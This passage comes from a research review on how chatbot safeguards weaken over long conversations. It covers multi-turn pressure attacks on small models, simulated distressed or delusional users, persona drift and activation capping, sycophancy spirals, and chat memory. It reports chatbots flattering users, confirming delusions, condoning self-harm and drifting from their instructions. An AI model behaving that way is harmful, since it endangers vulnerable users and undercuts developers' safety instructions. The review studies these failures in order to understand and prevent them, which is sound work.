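|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Roughly 70% of each fall had happened by the sixth reply, within the first dozen turns, so a six-reply test would have caught most of it. The next 45 replies accounted for only another 16 to 23 percentage points. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found a similar pattern over three replies. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5, and then to 5.5.

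The user's messages became milder, most clearly past depth 30 or 40, where Llama Guard labeled around half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because the messages became more harmful.

A more mundane explanation is possible, however. A user who has just received part of what they wanted can ask for the rest with a polite message that is harmless on its own, such as "what comes next?" Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a message labeled safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so many of the unsafe replies at depth 101 may have extended an unsafe answer the model had already begun to give.

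This is part of why Salmani and Lewis do not blame length alone. A model that had spent those 100 turns discussing gardening might refuse the request as firmly as it did at the start, but the experiment did not test this. It also covers only two requests and relies on one classifier, and they present it as a proof of concept.

### Users in distress

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 psychiatric patients, each with a life history, a psychological weak point and a plan for gradually raising the pressure on the chatbot. GPT-5.2 played the patients and judged the replies. The chatbots tested were DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Each conversation ended at the first reply that crossed a boundary, or after 20 rounds of one message and one reply (40 turns).

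When the patients followed their plans regardless of what the chatbot wrote, 87.3% of the conversations ended in a breach. When they adapted, pressing on whatever seemed weakest in the last reply, 88% did. Around half of the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious person that they will definitely be fine. Such promises can do harm, because people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder may come to need more and more reassurance, but they are much less serious than encouraging self-harm. Some replies did condone self-harm, but these were less common.

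A constant 10% chance of a breach at each reply would produce a breach rate of 87% over 20 rounds, so the 87% figure alone doesn't establish a decline. With that constant chance, the first breach would come at about round 7 on average among the conversations that had one. It came later with the fixed plans, at round 9.2, so the risk probably rose along the way, but Cheng and colleagues had written those plans to get harder round by round. With the adaptive patients, it came earlier, at round 4.6, so the risk was concentrated near the start. The same models failed late or early depending on how the patient behaved, which suggests that pressure mattered more than length.

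*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) audited nine widely used chatbots with simulated vulnerable users and also found that risk typically accumulated over several turns.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, measured the language of the conversation rather than the safety of the replies. They took 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about paranoia, hallucinations, feelings of unreality and similar experiences, and matched them with people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small model, GPT-5-nano, used five of a person's posts to imitate them in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

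The score rose by about 0.02 a turn for the first group with all three chatbots, and fell by a little over 0.01 a turn for the comparison group. It moved in the same direction for each group in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

This score is a rough measure because the classifier was trained to distinguish posts in one set of forums from posts in another. It therefore partly detects the subject, and a calm, accurate explanation of feelings of unreality might score high. The simulated user, GPT-5-nano, could also have caused the rise. It had read five posts about an unreal world and might have drifted further into that theme with any conversation partner.

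A better comparison keeps the user's distress the same in both conditions and changes only whether a delusion accompanies it. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Delusion* with 30 invented people based on 40 reported cases. Each person appeared in two versions, one with a delusion (for example, that the chatbot was sentient or that they had a spiritual mission) and one without. In both versions, distress grew on the same schedule over 16 rounds (32 turns), and the last four rounds included thoughts of self-harm or of harming others.

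The delusion's effect varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models in 53% to 61%. In the conversations without a delusion, all six models scored below 6% on the same measure.

The models also differed in how their behavior changed over the conversation. When the user had a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 directed them to outside help in 67% of conversations at the first sign of mild distress, and in nearly all by the eighth round. OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, rarely did so at any point, so it makes little sense to call its behavior here a decline. Even in the last four rounds, it offered such help in only 8.3% of replies, compared with 37.2% when the user was equally distressed but not delusional.

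Aquilina and colleagues also varied how long the user stayed mildly or moderately distressed before the crisis, but detected no difference in the average results. Because the crisis always came in the last four rounds, the test can't separate the effect of being further into the conversation from the effect of a more serious message.

### Warning the model about the user's state

Two of these studies tried to stop the problem during the conversation. Shimgekar and colleagues gave the chatbot the delusion score of the user's latest message before each reply. The score then fell over the conversation with all three models, by 0.017 to 0.019 a turn. This result is also their best evidence that the chatbots had contributed to the rise. The simulated users worked as before and only the chatbot's instructions changed, so its replies must account for at least part of the difference.

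Aquilina and colleagues found that a warning could easily fail. They used the four open-weight models because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had little room to improve. In one condition, the model assessed the user's level of distress before replying. This cut the odds of a more harmful rating by 64% when there was no delusion, but by only about 3% when there was one.

When asked, the models rated the distress as moderate in at least 88% of the late messages from delusional users, close to the figure for the other users. Although they labeled the distress correctly, their replies went along with the delusion.

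In the most effective approach, the models checked for delusional beliefs and drafted a recommendation on how to respond before they replied. This made them less likely to confirm delusions and nearly doubled the odds that a reply would suggest outside help, but they still suggested it less often than in the conversations without a delusion. Checking for delusions without drafting a recommendation had no statistically clear effect on how often the models confirmed them. Asking the models to summarize the conversation first made them less likely to suggest help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.

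A bare score was enough in one study, but an assessment was not enough in the other. One plausible reason is that Shimgekar and colleagues used a separate, trained classifier, while Aquilina and colleagues relied on the chatbot's own judgment, which was sometimes poor. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages that were merely distressed. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a conversation can contain less delusion-related language without the chatbot replying safely to a person at risk.

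Neither study shows how much a warning improves the reply to a given message. The simulated user reacted to each reply, so a better early reply changed the later messages. A product designer would welcome this, but it means the results combine the warning's direct benefit with the effect of an easier conversation.

### When a longer conversation makes a model more careful

With a fixed script, every model receives the same messages regardless of its replies. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins by asking about online tracking and slowly develops psychotic beliefs involving the chatbot. In late 2025 the researchers sent the script to 15 models, one message a day, and four trained psychology students rated the replies.

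Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to treat the messages as possible signs of illness on days 5 and 6, and did so consistently from about day 10. Two versions of GPT-5.1 started on days 7 and 14 but were consistent only from days 21 and 24, and neither ever suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot. GPT-4o started on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never treated the messages this way. As the man got worse, these models offered him more emotional support but continued to discuss his suspicions as ordinary questions.

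The message on day 25 is far more alarming than the one on day 2, so a model that is more careful on day 25 has not necessarily become safer. A warning can also come too early. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the man to step away from the chatbot on day 3, when he had reported one bad night and some worry about being watched. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure because it treats an ordinary worry as an illness before trying to understand it. They ran only one conversation with each model, so some of these dates might differ in a second run.

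Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, came closer to isolating the effect of conversation history. A researcher playing a depressed, withdrawn man called Lee had a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, in which Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. The team then gave five models the same set of test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116. Each model received the earlier replies as if it had written them. Human raters scored the answers for risk and safety.

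GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. They often used the relationship in the transcript, taking responsibility for the earlier replies before steering Lee back toward reality, so that the change would not feel like a betrayal.

The same text could push models in opposite directions, because a longer history gives a model both more bad replies to imitate and more reason to be careful. By turn 116, for example, Lee believes he can edit reality, but his latest message alone does not show this. The test cannot separate the effect of the amount of history from that of its severity, because Lee's beliefs became more extreme as the conversation went on. It also used only one invented user.

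### Adding real history before the same message

The experiment most relevant to long-conversation decline is part of *DelusionEval*, in which Moore and colleagues had models write new replies to passages of up to 20 messages from the harmed users' real conversations. They repeated the test for GPT-5.4, adding up to 400 of the messages that came just before each passage. The user's latest message and the recent conversation around it stayed the same, so only the amount of earlier conversation changed.

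When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to the short passages. With 350 earlier messages added, it failed in 41.1%. Part of that increase may reflect a change in the sample, because the 30.0% covers all the passages, while the 41.1% can only cover those with at least 350 messages before them. The self-harm passages also came from just six people.

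A longer history also contains more bad replies, which the model might imitate. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the two influences with a regression:

chance of the behavior = α + β₁ × (added messages ÷ 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with that behavior ÷ 0.1) + error

Here β₁ is the change for every 100 added messages, holding constant the share of earlier replies that showed the same behavior. It was about +6 percentage points for relationship behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest, and +4 for the group of behaviors labeled delusional. It was −4 for discouraging harm. For sycophancy and facilitating harm, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

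So length, or something that comes with it, affected GPT-5.4 even after this adjustment. The regression does not account for what the users wrote, and the content of 300 more messages from someone losing touch with reality probably affects the replies too. The judge model also read the preceding messages, so a longer history could have changed its labels as well as GPT-5.4's replies.

On the short passages, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o, and never facilitated self-harm. The "delusional" group also includes mystical talk and claims of sentience, which were much more common, so a 4-point rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model endorsed more delusions. The clearest danger in these results is a reply that leaves out the protective step, which a filter for harmful text would not catch.

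### How the experiments compare

The table converts every length to turns.

| Study | Length | Chatbot models | User | Judge | Change over the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmani and Lewis | 12 or 102 turns | Three open-weight models | Model with a harmful aim | Llama Guard 4 | Fewer safe replies |
| Cheng and colleagues | Up to 40 turns | DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 | Simulated patients | GPT-5.2 | Most conversations reach a breach; timing depends on the patient |
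| Shimgekar and colleagues | 20, 34 or 50 turns | GPT-5, Llama-8B, Qwen-8B | Imitations of Reddit users | Trained classifier | More delusion-related language for vulnerable users |
| Aquilina and colleagues | 32 turns | Four open-weight models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 | Simulated, with or without a delusion | Qwen3-30B | Claude Haiku 4.5 intervenes early and more often; the weakest models barely intervene |
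| Sterna and colleagues | 60 turns over 30 days | 15 models | Fixed script | Four psychology students | Most become more careful, some very late; four never recognize the illness |
| Nicholls and colleagues | 0, 50 or 116 turns of history | Five commercial models | Researcher playing a role | Human raters | Three tend to worsen, two improve |
| Moore and colleagues | Up to 400 extra turns of history | GPT-5.4 | Logs of real harmed users | GPT-5.1 | Some behaviors worsen, others do not change |

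### From small models under pressure to a person in distress

Salmani and Lewis's numbers poorly predict how a current product would respond to a distressed person. The user in their tests pursues one forbidden aim for the whole conversation. For the numbers to apply, the effect of that pressure and, independently, the weakness of small models would both have to carry over. Someone in distress may well be persistent, but usually in asking for comfort or agreement. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of persistence also works on larger models, although it mostly produced excessive reassurance.

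The weakness of small models generalizes less well to large commercial ones. In Aquilina and colleagues' test, the gap between GPT-5.5 and the smaller open-weight models was far larger than any plausible effect of 16 more rounds. But large commercial models can also decline. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, both recent products when Nicholls and colleagues tested them, tended to get worse with more conversation history.

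For a strong general-purpose chatbot, the *DelusionEval* results are a better guide than the drop from 100% to 22%. They suggest a modest decline of a few percentage points per 100 messages, in some behaviors but not others. Even that could matter a great deal to someone who sends hundreds of messages a day. But it would be unwise to extrapolate much beyond the 400 added messages. That is a long history for an experiment, but the longest conversation in the harmed users' logs has 5,067 messages.

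Most of these researchers sent messages straight to a model through a developer interface, without the persistent memory, system prompt and filters that an app adds. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit built around 20-turn conversations, compares results from the developer interface with results from the app and notes that researchers almost never test the apps people use. Leaving out the app's features could make a chatbot look either safer or less safe than it is in use. A filter might block an unsafe reply, while memory might carry a delusion from last month into a new conversation. Moore and colleagues suspect that their test underestimates the problem in some real settings for this reason.

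Another weakness of simulated users is that nobody knows how well a language model imitates a person in crisis. Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists instead had adults pose as teenagers to test the chatbots. Vasan's conclusion that GPT-5, a 2025 model, missed harmful patterns over longer conversations is an expert's judgment, not a failure rate, but it comes from people trained to recognize those patterns. The newest models in the table, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, have successors that none of these experiments tested.

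## Why would safeguards weaken as a conversation grows?

Some models reply less safely late in a conversation, but the experiments that found this mostly do not show why. At least six mechanisms could contribute, and several could act in the same conversation. The remedy should depend on the mechanism. Repeating an early instruction should help if it has lost its influence, but if the model is copying its own earlier replies, someone may have to remove or correct them.

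### Safety training on short examples

Safety training works best on inputs that resemble the training examples. Salmani and Lewis write that most safety training uses short, single-prompt examples and gives feedback on isolated replies. A dangerous question at depth 2 would then look much like those examples, but after 399 turns of other text it would not, and the learned refusal might carry over only in part.

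Salmani and Lewis did not test this explanation. The papers they cite for it date from 2022 and 2023, and developers may have added many more long conversations since then.

*IHBench* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by testing whether voice agents can return to a task after an interruption. Success became less likely later in the conversation in 24 of 26 model configurations. Each additional user message lowered the log-odds of success by an average of 0.053 for open-weight models and 0.016 for closed models, which would cut the odds by about 41% and 15% over ten messages. Training on short recordings could explain why the open-weight models declined faster, but so could their size or the way they process audio. The test measures competence at a task, which may decline differently from safety.

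If safeguards weaken because training examples are short, they should weaken in any long conversation, even four hundred turns about gardening. They should also weaken less in models trained on long conversations. OpenAI reported that training for long tasks kept a model aligned for longer, which fits the second prediction, although the report concerns models working alone.

### Early instructions lose influence

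Most chatbots use a transformer, a type of network that gives every earlier token a weight each time it produces a new one. These weights, called attention, add up to 1, so a longer conversation divides the same total among more tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 500 tokens would get half of it after 500 tokens of conversation and 1% after 49,500.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested how long a chatbot keeps following its system prompt in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each round they replaced the latest user message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer. Over eight rounds (16 turns), Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less and began to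 follow the other copy's.

In a smaller Llama 2 model, attention to the system prompt also fell over the conversation. It stayed fairly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, a pattern that uniform dilution cannot explain. Li and colleagues therefore presented fading attention as a hypothesis. They also tried raising attention to the system prompt by replacing its share of attention, *s*, with *s*^*k*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a general-knowledge test.

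So attention affects how well a model follows an instruction, but extra attention might help even if fading attention did not cause the drift. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) adds to the doubt that fading attention is the cause. It reports that in conversations of several turns, an attention boost that grew with the length of the text worked no better than a constant boost of the same average size.

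Xiang also measured how fast a prompt's effect on a model's internal states fades, by putting identical text after two different prompts and comparing the states. Any remaining difference must come from the prompts. In trained models, this difference shrank roughly as *t*^−α, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size when *t* grows tenfold. Xiang tested small models over at most about 2,000 tokens, or ten turns of 200 tokens each, so the same rate may not hold over hundreds of turns.

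Newer models still follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,400 conversations with 50 user messages each (100 turns) and instructions that people had given real chatbots, such as making every response snarky. When a single instruction came at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by an average of 26% across 11 models. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by at most 12%.

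When a new instruction replaced the old one, compliance returned to its starting level, even at the 41st user message. This counts against the idea that long inputs are a problem in themselves, since an instruction given late should then do worse from the outset. But compliance also fell faster after a replacement than it had the first time, so the earlier conversation did have some effect. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) notes that repeating instructions at the end of a long list of requirements also helps, often bringing compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

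Two studies found less of a problem, although neither is strong evidence against it. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far three open-weight models strayed from the replies GPT-4.1 would probably have given. The gap leveled off, and reminders made it smaller, but one of the two tests ran for only eight rounds, too few to reveal a slow decline. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) found that models remembered 12 facts and rules surprisingly well through 200 rounds of distracting text. In each round, however, the model had to summarize the session or answer a question that relied on those facts, so its recent replies would have repeated many of them.

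Whether a safeguard can weaken in this way depends on where it is stored. An instruction in the system prompt can lose influence, and so can a warning sign in the user's early messages, such as Martin's remark at depth 20 about his tablets. Safety training changes the model's internal settings, so it doesn't rely on an early passage that could lose influence. Fading instructions could also make some chatbots safer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work in which models eventually returned to their default way of replying. For a companion chatbot instructed never to break character, that default may well be more careful.

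### Earlier replies set a pattern

A language model first learns to continue text in keeping with what came before. Once a conversation shows the assistant giving in, giving in again is a natural way to continue it.

If an unsafe reply makes the next reply more likely to be unsafe, the failure rate can rise during a conversation even if length has no effect of its own. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply 1% of the time after a safe one and 95% of the time after an unsafe one. The failure rate is then 1% at the first reply, about 8% at the tenth and 16% at the fiftieth, and levels off at about 17%. In any conversation with no unsafe reply so far, the risk at the next reply is still 1%. Salmani and Lewis's results have a similar shape, with most of the fall near the start, though other mechanisms could produce that too.

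The clearest experiments use arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, looking up and adding a new number each round. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and checked its accuracy at the 100th round. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length itself had some effect, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less affected by errors in the history, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem.

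Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tried to separate the effects of length and pattern in simulated stock trading. An agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch back to its main one. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents switched back much more reliably. When they kept the user messages and replaced only the agent's replies with nonsense, agents strayed further as the number of nonsense replies increased. Most of the correlations behind this comparison were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

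A bad history can also affect a model that would not have produced it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same trading simulation and found that newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini, which had abandoned the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its mistakes, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. A chat product could cause the same problem if it moves a troubled conversation to a better model but keeps the old replies.

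Models often repeat the particular mistakes already in a conversation. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of seven models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions matched an error that the user or the assistant had already made. Some of these matches are coincidence, since with four options, a third of wrong answers would match a single planted error by chance, and two thirds would match one of two planted errors. A mistake may still hurt a model's performance after the model recognizes it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B did much worse on a number puzzle even after correctly judging that the draft solution it was given was wrong, although other models partly recovered.

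The safety evidence also suggests that chatbots imitate their earlier replies, though less clearly. Anthropic's models had trouble changing course when they continued conversations that older models had handled badly, and in the logs of harmed users, a chatbot's delusional messages strongly predicted more of them. But imitation cannot explain the first unsafe reply, and it does not seem to explain everything after that, since some of GPT-5.4's behaviors in *DelusionEval* worsened with conversation length even after an adjustment for earlier bad replies.

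Suppose two conversations have the same length and the same user messages, but the chatbot gave only careful replies in one and several bad replies in the other. This explanation, unlike the others, predicts that the next reply will be worse in the second conversation.

### Drift from the assistant character

Before safety training, a language model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Later training makes a helpful assistant the default. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, looked for that default inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

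Researchers had language models answer questions in 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded each model's average internal activity as a long list of numbers. They did the same while the model behaved as usual. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the usual activity to get a direction they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model is keeping to its default character. When they pushed a model's activity toward the assistant end, it gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Pushing the other way made it more willing to take on other identities, and a strong push often made it sound mystical.

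Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 rounds (30 turns). Coding and writing help barely moved the tested models from the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved all three tested models well away from it. The messages that moved them most included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice.

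In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role in one message and asked a harmful question in the next. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, though the correlations were only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant end.

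To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. At certain layers of the network, they adjusted the activity *h* like this:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the direction of the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3. If the position is 12, it adds nothing.

This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Performance did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The 60% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many settings and chose the best one using these same tests. It also comes from single prompts, so it is weak evidence about long conversations.

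There are only a few case studies. In one, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the limit in place, Qwen no longer supported the delusion, and Llama recognized the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

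"Drift" may be a misleading word here. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, and much less on where the model was before. A model can therefore move away step by step because the user's messages do. This is closer to the version of Martin's story in which his own state worsens than to one in which a safeguard weakens with length.

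The weakening should also be reversible. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information and then answered a series of ordinary how-to questions. By the end it was back near the assistant end of the axis, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. If this mechanism dominates, a chatbot should be about as safe after 400 turns of coding as it was before, but it might be less safe after 20 turns of intimate disclosure. All three models are small by current standards and none reasoned before answering, so the effect may be different in the chatbots most people use.

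### Old text leaves the context window

Cutting or summarizing old turns to fit the context window can remove a warning sign. Suppose a user mentions his medication and later asks for tips on working through the night. If the chat product has cut the earlier turn, the request looks harmless, and even a perfectly trained model would probably just answer it.

A product can also search the history and pass on only the parts that seem relevant to the latest message. According to *Rhea* (2025), which proposes a memory system for chatbots, such a search can leave out standing instructions because they are unrelated to the current subject. A search could miss a remark about tablets for the same reason, since it has little obvious connection with working at night. If the product keeps the full history instead, the instruction is still there, but the large amount of other text can weaken its effect.

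Summaries may be risky too, as they were for delusional users in Aquilina and colleagues' test.

Unlike the other mechanisms, cutting old turns when the context window fills should cause a sudden change at a predictable depth. At 200 tokens a turn, for example, a 32,000-token window fills after 160 turns, so this mechanism cannot explain a decline in the first dozen turns. The change could also be an improvement, because the cut removes bad replies that the model might otherwise have imitated.

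### User and chatbot reinforce each other

The last mechanism is the delusional spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical model of one to test whether it requires a gullible user.

In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. They are in fact safe, but the user's belief in the danger starts at 0.5. Each round consists of one message and one reply:

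- The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to the current belief. Someone who is 60% convinced of the danger voices that view 60% of the time.
- The bot draws two pieces of evidence. Because vaccines are safe, each is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If they were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed.
- With probability π, the bot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces truthfully, chosen at random.
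- The user trusts the bot to be impartial and updates the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose the first reply is alarming. The belief that vaccines are dangerous becomes:

(0.5 × 3/5) ÷ (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

A second alarming reply raises the person's confidence in the belief to 69%. Each alarming reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5, so confidence passes 99% once alarming replies outnumber reassuring ones by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral, because a person that certain might act on the belief.

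Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds (200 turns) for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. An impartial bot almost never caused a spiral; under the simulation's rules, the chance is below (2/3)^12, or 0.8%. When the bot was always sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in a spiral. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial bot. For π = 0.5, treating the same rules as a random walk gives an upper limit of about 31%. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, which they treat as a rough guide.

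The feedback explains why the rates are so high. A single alarming reply is enough to raise the user's belief to 0.6. At that belief and π = 0.5, the next reply is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. At any higher belief, alarming replies are more likely than reassuring ones, and each one makes another more likely.

In a second version, the user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates both π and the danger of vaccines. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range they became less common, because a bot that nearly always agrees is easy to detect.

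Preventing the bot from lying also helped only partly, since it could still choose which true facts to mention. With an informed user, this caused more spirals than making facts up, probably because it is harder to notice. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, both suspected at some point that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral.

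The most questionable assumption is that every reply brings new, independent evidence. Real chatbots often rephrase what they have already written, and a rational person would not count the same fact twice. If the bot had only five alarming facts, the belief could not pass 88%, however long the conversation ran.

The starting belief of 0.5 matters too. Someone who gave an idea a one-in-a-million chance would need a margin of 46 confirming replies instead of 12, and would hardly ever voice the idea for the bot to confirm. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the spiral rates but doesn't change the pattern between conditions. Their model is better at explaining how someone who is unsure becomes certain than how someone like Brooks first came to entertain an outlandish idea.

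The simulated user also hears from nobody else. Outside information would help, but perhaps less than one might hope. Even if the user saw one independent news item per round, an always-sycophantic bot would still push the user's belief in the wrong direction, on average, once that belief passed 60%. But a real person might trust a doctor or a sister far more than a chatbot, and the model doesn't account for this. Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people probably are too. That seems right for people who trust a chatbot as much as the simulated user does, but someone who distrusts it from the start could be safer than the ideal reasoner.

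In this model, the bot's tendency to flatter never changes, but a judge who counted replies supporting the false belief would see an increase. At π = 0.5, these replies rise from 45% in the first round to about 70% once the user is nearly certain, because the user voices the belief more often. As with a user whose state worsens, starting a fresh conversation would help little.

### How well supported the mechanisms are

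There is good evidence that, in general, instructions lose influence as a conversation grows and models imitate their earlier replies. Researchers have changed the instruction or the history directly and seen the model's behavior change. But most of that work concerns style, arithmetic or trading, so the size of either effect on safety is uncertain. The evidence that instructions fade is also stronger than the evidence that attention causes the fading.

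Three other mechanisms are plausible. Short training examples would explain why safeguards seem to weaken somewhat with length even after a clean history, but *IHBench* could not separate the effect of training data from that of other differences between models. Drift from the assistant character has good experimental support inside three small models, where limiting the drift changed the replies. It is unclear whether this drift builds up with length or just follows the user's latest message. Mutual reinforcement follows logically from the assumptions of Chandra and colleagues, and the logs of harmed users are consistent with it, but the Chandra simulation involved no real people.

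None of the work described here tested whether losing old text causes unsafe replies. *Rhea* measured instruction following and reply quality, and Salmani and Lewis's conversations were probably too short to fill a modern context window.

Of the six explanations, only mutual reinforcement requires no decline in the model. If a chatbot's first reply is already too agreeable, a developer could make its thousandth reply exactly as safe as the first and still leave this danger in place.

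## What changes over months of use?

Most mechanisms that could weaken safeguards depend on text building up within one conversation, but someone who uses a chatbot for a year may start hundreds of conversations. Few of these start completely fresh. The product may bring back notes from earlier conversations, the company may have replaced the model since the last one, and the person may have come to rely on the chatbot in ways that change what they write.

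### How memory works in a chatbot

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) explains that chatbot memory usually works in three steps. Software extracts short notes about the user from a conversation. When the user later sends a new message, the software retrieves notes that seem relevant and inserts them into the context window with that message.

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026). In April 2024 it saved a note mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. A larger version, introduced in June 2026, also keeps notes current, so a planned trip is recorded as a past one after its date.

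It is hard to know exactly what the model receives from past chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches them only when that seems likely to improve a reply. Users can read a summary of what it remembers and sometimes a list of sources below a reply, but either can be incomplete. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so someone who deletes a disturbing conversation to start afresh may still carry part of it into the next one.

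After three weeks, the notes on Martin might record that he has a sister, is starting a business and likes encouragement, but omit that he stopped taking his tablets. OpenAI lists three aims for good memory: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and staying current. Martin's liking for encouragement is clearly a preference, but a single remark about medication could look like an old detail. If he asks in a new conversation for tips on working through the night, the model may be given his preference for encouragement without the fact that makes the question alarming. OpenAI now keeps separate safety notes for some high-risk cases of this kind.

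### Whether memory makes a chatbot more agreeable

*PersistBench* (2026) reserves the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a question deserves a neutral, factual answer but the model adjusts its answer to fit the user's remembered beliefs or traits. The term excludes intended uses of memory, such as suggesting suitable restaurants to a user the chatbot remembers is vegetarian.

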